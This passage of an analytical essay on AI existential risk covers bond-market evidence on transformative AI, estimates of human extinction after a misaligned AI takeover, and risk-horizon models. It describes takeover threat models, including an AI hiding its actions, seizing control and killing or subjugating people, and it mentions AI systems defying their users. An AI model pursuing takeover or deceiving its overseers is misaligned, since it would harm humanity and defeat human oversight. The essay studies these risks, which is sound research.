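*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this argument to the whole economy. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead in twenty years or expect AI to make them rich. When people save less, borrowers have to pay more, so either belief should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation).

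The three economists set out the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The simplest version is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another, and ρ combines impatience with the annual risk of death. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, gives 31%.

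Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real rates using inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields measure real rates fairly directly, and professional forecasts for 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, averaging about half a point. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates, although this extends the pattern far beyond the data. Expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in rates.

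Chow and colleagues' evidence on how people respond to the prospect of death comes mainly from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found little research on how whole populations save when they face a shared danger.

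Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in January 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. By 31 March 2026, the US 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was still within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they expected 30% growth. He acknowledged that interest rates could hardly show whether investors expected 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%.

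Interest rates are also a poor way to detect a moderate risk of extinction. An annual extinction risk raises interest rates by about the same amount. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, so it would add about a third of a percentage point, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. If investors shared Shlegeris's estimate of a 35% chance of takeover within ten years, and thought a takeover would make their savings worthless, ten-year real rates should be about four percentage points higher. Low rates are evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth or a large danger soon, but a donor can't use them to determine whether investors put the risk of extinction at 0.4% or 10%.

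Investors who do expect extinction may also have little influence on prices. They can borrow and spend, but banks limit how much they lend without collateral. They can bet that rates will rise by shorting long-term bonds. A 30-year bond with a single payment at maturity loses about a quarter of its value if its yield rises by one percentage point. But the bet is useful only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings, so someone who expects them to stay calm until the end has no reason to make it.

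High interest rates would also be ambiguous, because fear of extinction and hope of abundance both raise them. Share prices don't resolve this ambiguity. Extinction would make shares worthless, but rapid growth could move their prices either way, because it would raise both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them. Uncertainty can also lower interest rates, because people may save more as a precaution if AI might make some of them rich and leave others without work.

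### What bond markets did as AI improved

Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. A columnist for Reuters attributed part of the rise in such rates to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested that explanation by adding up the changes in their four estimates of the long-run rate over the three days around each major AI release. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. AI news therefore doesn't seem to have caused the rise, unless investors changed their minds about AI mainly between releases.

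In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found the same pattern around 30 AI release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields on long-term government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument, yields should instead rise if good news about AI makes investors expect either abundance or extinction.

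Economists have several explanations for how AI could speed up growth without raising interest rates. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if AI enriches people who own risky assets while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. Others suggest that the gains go to wealthy households, who save most of them, or that faster growth would make US government debt safer. The safer-debt explanation fits the data less well, because the cost of insuring against a US default changed little around the releases. If any of these explanations is right, low interest rates are weaker evidence against transformative AI than they seemed in 2023.

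The releases might also have made investors less afraid of extinction. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the annual probability of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points. They consider these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. A change in the probability of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, and their relative prices changed. The model treats both extinction and unlimited abundance as extreme outcomes, since a bond would be worthless in either. So even if investors did come to think an extreme outcome was less likely, bond prices could not show whether they had become less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about abundance.

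## How often losing control to AI would mean extinction

Most published estimates are for an AI takeover, or for extinction and disempowerment together. The probability of extinction through takeover is the probability of takeover multiplied by the chance that a takeover leads to extinction. If these are 20% and 25%, the result is 5%. AI could also cause extinction without a takeover, for example if a person used it to start a pandemic that killed everyone. If the chance of extinction is 0.5% when there is no takeover, this adds another 0.4 percentage points (80% × 0.5%).

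Christiano's 2023 estimates put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, which implies that a takeover would kill most people about half the time. The chance that it would kill everyone is lower, unless every takeover that kills most people also kills the rest.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that helped to develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published a study of AI and human extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Vermeer, explains how he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they ignored any disaster that left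 survivors.

The team examined three threats and found nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. An engineered pandemic was a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill 99.99994%, including people who had isolated themselves. The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, so to cause extinction this way, an AI would need to organise a huge industrial effort without international monitors stopping it.

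Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any one of them would fail. The team found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out.

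This is useful evidence against scenarios in which an AI wipes out humanity in a single act. It does not give a probability, and Vermeer doubts that such probabilities help policymakers. The starting hypothesis was also hard to disprove, because a scenario can be fairly likely to end in extinction without conclusively doing so.

The study also covers less of what happens after a takeover. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that won control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The group also asks why an AI more capable than people would limit itself to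 the three threats RAND chose.

An AI that had taken over would already control the important physical systems and have much less need to hide. If it could also maintain itself, the only item on RAND's list it would lack is the aim of causing extinction. Extinction may not require that aim, since people could die as a side effect of something else the AI was doing.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt estimates a roughly 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. He expects about half of the people then alive to die in such a takeover. He calls these estimates very speculative. He thinks side effects are the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover.

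An AI that wanted to expand its industry as fast as possible could make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by producing enough heat to boil the oceans. Greenblatt thinks it would kill everyone if it had no reason at all to keep people alive. But sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and running digital copies of their minds might take only a trillionth of what the AI could reach.

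So a very weak motive could be enough to protect people. The AI might have picked up some concern for people in training, or it might expect a reward from others who care about them, such as an alien civilisation it might later meet. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such motive at 85%. He allows about a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, or rival AI systems might be competing so closely that any that delayed would lose out. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a weak motive protects people. He raises this slightly because the motive might be strong, or the AI might not want rapid growth at all.

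| Cause of death after a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AI wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that it amounts to death | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts on the way | 25% of people die on average, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% |

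The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds 26 percentage points to the expected death toll, bringing it to about half of all people.

The takeover itself might kill almost nobody or most of humanity. A weaker AI would be more likely to kill on a large scale, because it would have more trouble securing its position while people were still alive. Greenblatt thinks a specific desire to kill people is unlikely, although AI training involves humans so heavily that it could leave AI systems with strange preferences about them.

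Greenblatt's definitions also affect the figures. He counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their mind without consent into someone very different, but not if they willingly become a digital copy. If everyone chose to live as software, he would therefore not call it extinction, though someone who counts only biological humans would. He also counts extinction that happens up to 300 years after the takeover.

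### Whether AI would care at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, says its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If all of that risk comes through a takeover, they must put both the chance of a takeover and the chance that it would lead to extinction above 90%. The book's title still overstates their certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

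Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that an AI could spare people with very few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight by giving up about 0.45 billionths of its energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over without a reason. Yudkowsky also doubts that AI systems would stop at a small share of the sunlight, because companies make more money from systems that pursue hard problems relentlessly and will keep training them to do so.

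Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives further reasons why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone. Living things contain energy it could use. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and killing them could be easier than preventing that. The second reason is strongest just after a takeover. Once an AI had machines throughout the solar system, watching a few billion people would take very little of its resources.

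Greenblatt agrees that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, so the dispute is mostly about his 85%. His figures allow a rough calculation of how much depends on it. Let m be the chance that the AI has some motive to keep people alive. Suppose that industrial growth kills everyone if it has none, and that the other two causes in the table keep their 4% and 5% chances of extinction. Then

P(extinction given takeover) = 1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95.

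If m is 85%, the chance that losing control to AI would mean extinction is 22%, close to Greenblatt's own figure. If m is 50%, the chance rises to 54%. One reader who found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible could not put m above 10–15%, which gives a chance between 86% and 91%. Disagreement about m alone is enough to produce nearly all of the gap between Greenblatt's and MIRI's estimates.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two arguments for a low probability that AI would care about humans in a way that protects them. First, they doubt that AI systems come to care a little about everything they read about, a tendency they suspect is peculiar to humans. Second, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that a slight concern would probably be the wrong kind. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit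 people to suit its other preferences. It might also hold them to the moral values of the 2020s forever, or grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world.

These examples are better evidence that the future would be bad than that everyone would die. People survive in most of them, though Greenblatt would count drastic editing as death. Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect none of these futures, because they think AI development is unlikely to produce even a distorted concern for people. But nobody has seen what a superhuman AI would want after thinking over its goals, so a figure near 0% for m seems as hard to justify as one near 100%.

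### Whether people would be worth keeping

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive because they are useful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies economists' models of bandits and dictators to an AI that places no value on human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips.

If governments can punish theft at a cost they are willing to bear, the AI does better by buying the zinc. Thompson then weakens humanity's position. When the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength, people can move to a rival's territory if it takes too much. When there is nowhere to go, the AI has an interest in people's future output, because those who lose everything stop producing. Let S be what it gets from taking everything at once, s what it gets in each later period from people with little reason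 to work, and T what it gets in every period from a tax that leaves them a reason to work. If it values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, it prefers the tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI taxes people instead of robbing them when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient, so he thinks it would rule as a rational autocrat even if it enslaved people, since healthy and educated slaves produce more.

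In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, because the AI cannot steal what they haven't made. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the AI, that they cannot leave, and that the AI is impatient.

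The argument depends on people producing something the AI cannot get more cheaply without them. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. An AI might leave mining to people and save its computing power for harder problems. Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes the weaker party continues to exist. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that a party does not need to trade if it can take the other's resources.

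Thompson's example changes a lot if the AI can also remove the people and put its own machines on their land. If the machines yield 60 in each later period, the AI gets 100 at once and 60 a period afterwards, which beats a tax of 40 however patient it is. Thompson's model leaves out this option because it assumes that output stays low once people have lost everything.

He does consider an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution, and suggests that humanity could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what people could offer such an AI if it could take whatever it wanted. The economic argument is therefore strongest for the years just after a takeover, when AI systems might still depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. It is much weaker once robots can do that work.

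Some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by giving them only short-term goals. Thompson warns that such a system would be more destructive if it gained power, and Greenblatt agrees that an impatient AI would be less willing to delay its growth for people's sake. But Greenblatt also thinks it would be less likely to attempt a takeover and more willing to make deals with people. Short-term goals could therefore lower the total risk of extinction even while raising the chance that a takeover would lead to it.

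### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin expects a takeover to kill far more people than Greenblatt does. He thinks AI will probably kill either very few people or almost all of them:

- a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population;
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%;
- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo.

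From this he calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of humanity on average. That figure follows if the last two groups include every takeover and the middle one kills half of humanity on average: (29% + 4%) / 37% = 89%. The chance of extinction given takeover is then at most 78% (29% / 37%), since some of the outcomes in the 29% leave a few people alive. But this assumes that every takeover kills many people. If 10 percentage points of the 63% were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the expected death toll from a takeover would fall to 70%.

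Levin gives several reasons for expecting so few outcomes in between. People would fight back as the oceans boiled, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options as carefully as Greenblatt and Thompson suppose, because present systems that defy their users often behave erratically or adopt a malicious persona.

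The last point is a good reason to distrust any argument that depends on an AI noticing a tiny benefit and acting on it. The argument about resistance is less convincing for a very powerful AI, which might disarm people without killing them. RAND's work also suggests that killing the last 1% of people is a separate and difficult step, at least for an AI that does not yet have robots everywhere.

| | Expected deaths given takeover | Extinction given takeover | Extinction through takeover, if takeover has a 20% chance |
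|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 50% | about 25% | 5% |
| Levin | about 89% | at most 78% | at most 16% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | nearly everyone | at least 90% | at least 18% |

### Which decisions depend on the answer

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreement about these figures should rarely change what anyone does. Most people who work on the problem consider permanent loss of control a disaster even if humans survive. Suppose human survival under AI rule would preserve a tenth of the future's value. A takeover then destroys 92.5% of that value on average if the chance of extinction is 25%, and 99% if it is 90%, so the case for preventing a takeover is almost the same. The chance of extinction matters more to someone who thinks people could live fairly well under AI rule. If survival would preserve half of the future's value, the average losses are 62.5% and 95%.

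It also matters moderately to someone who counts only people alive today. With a 20% chance of takeover and a population of eight billion, Greenblatt's estimate implies 800 million expected deaths and Levin's implies about 1.4 billion. Either number would justify a lot of work.

The chance that an AI takeover would cause extinction matters most to a donor who counts only extinction. One grant might lower the chance of takeover by 100 in a million, while another lowers the chance of extinction from a natural or man-made pandemic by 40 in a million. If 25% of takeovers would lead to extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the AI grant lowers extinction risk by only 25 in a million, so the donor should fund pandemic work. At 90%, the AI grant lowers extinction risk by 90 in a million and is the better choice. A donor who regards permanent disempowerment as equally bad would choose the AI grant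 in both cases.

Some work could also change the factor itself. Researchers might try to make even a badly misaligned AI more likely to want people to survive, or governments might prepare for the pandemics and attacks that could accompany a failed takeover. Greenblatt notes that such measures could save many lives without preventing an eventual takeover, so they matter much more to someone trying to prevent deaths than to someone mainly concerned with who controls the future.

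## How the length of the horizon changes the estimate

Carlsmith estimated the risk up to 2070, the tournament forecasters estimated it up to 2100, and Greenblatt counted extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover. A longer period can only raise the total risk. How much it adds depends on the hazard rate, which may stay the same forever or may be high for one short period and then fall. The value of safety work also depends heavily on which of these is true.

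### Constant and uncertain hazards

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts the present risk of a man-made existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year, to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Any constant annual risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. At 0.1% a year, the total risk would be 7% over 75 years, 63% over 1,000 years and 99.995% over 10,000.

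Nobody knows the true rate, though. Suppose a person gives equal credence to an annual risk of 0.001% and one of 1%.

| Period | Risk at 0.001% a year | Risk at 1% a year | Average | Credence in the low rate after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 years | 0.07% | 53% | 26% | 68% |
| 1,000 years | 1.0% | 99.995% | 50% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 years | 9.5% | almost 100% | 55% | almost 100% |

The total risk rises quickly at first and then hardly at all for thousands of years. If the high rate is the true one, humanity almost certainly dies out within the first thousand years, so anyone alive after that can be confident that the rate is low. Averaging the two rates and applying the result of about 0.5% a year throughout gives a risk of 31% over 75 years, which is a slight overestimate, and 99% over 1,000 years, which is far too high.

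When the extinction rate is uncertain, the lower estimate matters most for the distant future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's estimate of the rate is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 years at a tenth of it. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, and most of that comes from the possibility that Ng is right.

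These calculations assume that the rate never changes, which few forecasters of AI risk believe. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave a probability of 0.12% by 2100. At a constant rate, that would come to about 1.5% over a thousand years, far below the 30% they gave for a broader set of bad outcomes in that time.

### State risk and transition risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish two kinds of risk from technology. State risk comes from having a technology, and it accumulates over time. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear weapons carries some chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes from the advance itself, such as switching on a new kind of AI whose behaviour nobody can predict.

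Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level, and g the speed at which technology advances. If all the risk is state risk, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A)/g dA.

Doubling the speed of technological development halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the hazard that accumulates there. Spending twenty years at a level with a 0.5% annual hazard carries a 9.5% risk of catastrophe, while spending ten years there carries a 4.9% risk. Faster development therefore lowers the total risk, as long as later levels are safe enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If they aren't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. It is also certain if development stops permanently at a level where some hazard remains.

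Transition risk depends on how speed affects the danger of each advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard at any moment proportional to g^ζ, where g is the speed of advance, so the total risk over a given set of advances is proportional to g^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, and going faster only brings the danger forward. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. A complete stop avoids all later advances, so it is the safest choice if transition risk is the only kind.

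When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed can be an intermediate one. Suppose a set of advances takes T years, the state hazard is 0.2% a year, and the transition hazard adds up to 2/T. The total risk is about 20% if the advances take 10 years, 12% if they take 32, and 20% again if they take 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the safest speed is typically above zero and may easily be high.

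The results on state risk apply when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together, including the protective ones, so they are not an argument for speeding up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration guarantees a catastrophe that humanity might otherwise have avoided.

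The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to a period of very fast AI progress, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every thinking task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would take 18 months at full speed. In a worked example, it uses a 75% risk of losing control of AI during that period, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Suppose half of this hazard is state risk and half is transition risk that doesn't depend on speed. If the same progress takes 36 months and nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, the state risk doubles and the total risk rises to 87.5%. While a complete pause lasted, it would stop the transition risk, but the AI systems already running would still be dangerous.

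In this model, slowing down helps only because researchers can use the time. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that slower progress gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but also prolongs exposure to existing systems. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, slowing down also helps directly.

Delaying AI also prolongs exposure to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might prevent, such as asteroid impacts and engineered pandemics. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural dangers add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, and even Stern's 0.1% a year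 is a tenth of the gain McAleese expected from alignment research. On these numbers, delay is worthwhile unless he overestimated that gain by a factor of ten, which is possible because the one-point figure is a guess.

### The time of perils

Since any constant hazard eventually ends in catastrophe, people who hope for a very long future must expect the hazard to fall almost to zero. Many of them think humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which technology has made it possible for people to destroy themselves. They believe that if humanity survives the next few centuries, it will have learned to control the danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting this and finds none convincing.

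Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how much wiser to expect humanity to become, or how that would lower the risk by so much. For example, in a united world, countries would care about everyone's survival instead of mainly their own people's. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so they would value preventing extinction at most twenty times as much as they do now. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

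Others expect people to settle on other planets, where a single disaster could not reach them all. This would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. A small colony on Mars would be very unlikely to stop an AI that had taken control of the Earth. Settlements light years apart might be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away.

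There is a stronger, economic argument that the annual risk of a man-made existential catastrophe could eventually fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the risk can then rise for a time and fall afterwards, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. In their simulation, the risk starts at 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

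Thorstad objected that an earlier version of this model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the main threats come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, resolves this objection. His other objection, that the model assumes governments choose the best policy, still applies. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others provide it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

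Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself might end the time of perils. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent every later catastrophe, the danger would last only until someone built one. Much of the case for putting alignment research above other causes depends on a claim like this. But preventing every catastrophe would require one system, or a group of cooperating systems, to have enough power to stop everyone else from doing anything dangerous. The same power could support a permanent dictatorship, which would also be an existential catastrophe. If rival governments each had an obedient superintelligence, the state risk might go up.

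### What cutting this century's risk is worth

Thorstad cares about the time of perils because of a surprising result. Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk r and is worth v if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century this is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century and the expected value of all the later ones, which together come to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The safety work is therefore worth

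fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so cutting it from 20% to 18% is worth a tenth of a century, the same as cutting it from 2% to 1.8%. A higher risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to prevent extinction, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect if it survives. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a related conclusion in economics, that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient and so reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it.

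The value of the cut remains modest under several more generous assumptions. If the second century is worth twice as much as this one, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth half as much as this century. If the second century is worth four times as much as this one, the third nine times as much, and so on, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as this century. If all centuries are worth the same but the cut applies to every one of them, it is worth five-ninths of a century, because humanity would still face an 18% risk every century.

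The result is very different if the danger passes. Let the risk be r for N centuries and q in every century after that. The value of the same cut becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The first term is never worth more than one century. The second term multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut when r is 20%.

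| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

The largest values require both a short period of danger and an extremely safe future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, or about 0.01% a century. So the bottom row requires nearly all man-made risk to disappear.

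A high estimate of this century's risk can now strengthen the case for safety work. If all the danger falls in this century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth ten times as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. If the danger lasts N centuries, the second term is largest when r is 1/N, which is 50% for two centuries and 10% for ten. Above that level, a higher risk estimate makes the same proportional cut less valuable, because humanity is too likely to die out in a later dangerous century.

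The length of the horizon also affects calculations in microdooms. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people overstate the value of safety work when they confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk, or ignore the background risk that remains. Cutting extinction risk this century from 20% to 18% averts 20,000 microdooms if there is no extinction risk afterwards. If each of the next four centuries also carries a 20% risk, humanity has only a 41% chance of surviving them, and the same cut averts about 8,200 microdooms.

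### Replies to Thorstad

Defenders of safety work answer that they don't need to show that the time of perils is likely. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. The 10% cut is then worth 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as under constant risk alone. Even a 0.06% chance of the time of perils would roughly double the cut's value compared with constant risk alone.

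Thorstad accepts that even a small probability of permanent safety would greatly strengthen the case for protecting the distant future. But he points out that the risk might fall for a while and then rise again. Suppose that after two dangerous centuries, nine out of every ten centuries are perfectly safe and the tenth carries a 20% risk. The future after those two centuries is then worth 49 centuries instead of 9,999, and the 10% cut is worth 0.8 centuries instead of 160. A 1% credence in that future adds almost nothing to the case. The disagreement is therefore about how much credence to give to a very low risk that never rises again. Thorstad is right that this is a much stronger claim than saying the present is unusually dangerous, but giving it a credence below 0.06% would also need a good argument.

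Another reply is that a risk per century is the wrong way to describe a danger that comes from a single event. Suppose building superintelligence carries a 20% risk whenever it happens, nothing else is dangerous, and each century has a 30% chance that someone builds it if nobody has yet. This century's risk is 6%. A constant 6% would add up to 46% over ten centuries, but here the total can never exceed 20%. The example works only if the danger ends with the event. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a single event, but the risk it created has lasted ever since.

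Thorstad acknowledges that his result also leaves a strong case for safety work that helps people alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction this century from 20% to 18% would save about 160 million of the present eight billion people in expectation. His argument casts doubt on the further claim that such work is worth astronomically more than anything else a donor could support.

### Timelines and end dates

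If most of the danger comes from powerful AI, a person's estimate for a given decade depends heavily on when they expect powerful AI to arrive. For example, two people might agree that it carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and that nothing else carries any, but disagree about when it will arrive. For simplicity, the table counts the whole risk when powerful AI arrives.

| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
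|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of powerful AI, person who expects it soon | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Risk of catastrophe, same person | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Chance of powerful AI, person who expects it later | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Risk of catastrophe, same person | 2% | 6% | 14% |

Two people's estimates of the risk by 2035 differ by a factor of five, but their estimates for 2100 are nearly equal. Someone who saw only the first person's 18% for 2100 and spread it evenly over the years until then would put the risk by 2035 at 2.4%, less than a quarter of that person's own estimate for 2035.

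These estimates can also change without any news about safety. If 2035 passes without powerful AI, the first person's estimate of the risk by 2100 drops from 18% to 16%, because powerful AI has become a little less likely to arrive this century. If it then arrives in 2036, the estimate rises to 20%.

A figure "by 2100" cannot be compared directly with one "within ten years of powerful AI". Christiano's 46% for irreversible damage to humanity's future covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, whenever that is. The AI Futures Project's 75% applies to 18 months of very fast progress. Someone who accepted that figure but gave such a period only a 10% chance of happening this century would put the risk from it by 2100 at 7.5%.

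To convert a ten-year figure into one for 2100, a forecaster has to multiply it by the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2090, allow for arrival between 2090 and 2100, and add the risk from before powerful AI and from after the ten years. The risk after the ten years can be large if AI comes soon. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, the ten-year figure leaves out 2040 to 2100. A remaining hazard of 0.1% a year over those sixty years would give humanity another 6% risk of extinction if it survived the first decade.

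## Direct estimates of what one more researcher achieves

A donor who knows what a 10% cut in the risk would be worth still has to estimate how many researchers it would take to achieve that cut. Nobody has measured this, so people have either asked specialists or built simple models from guesses.

### The most that research could achieve

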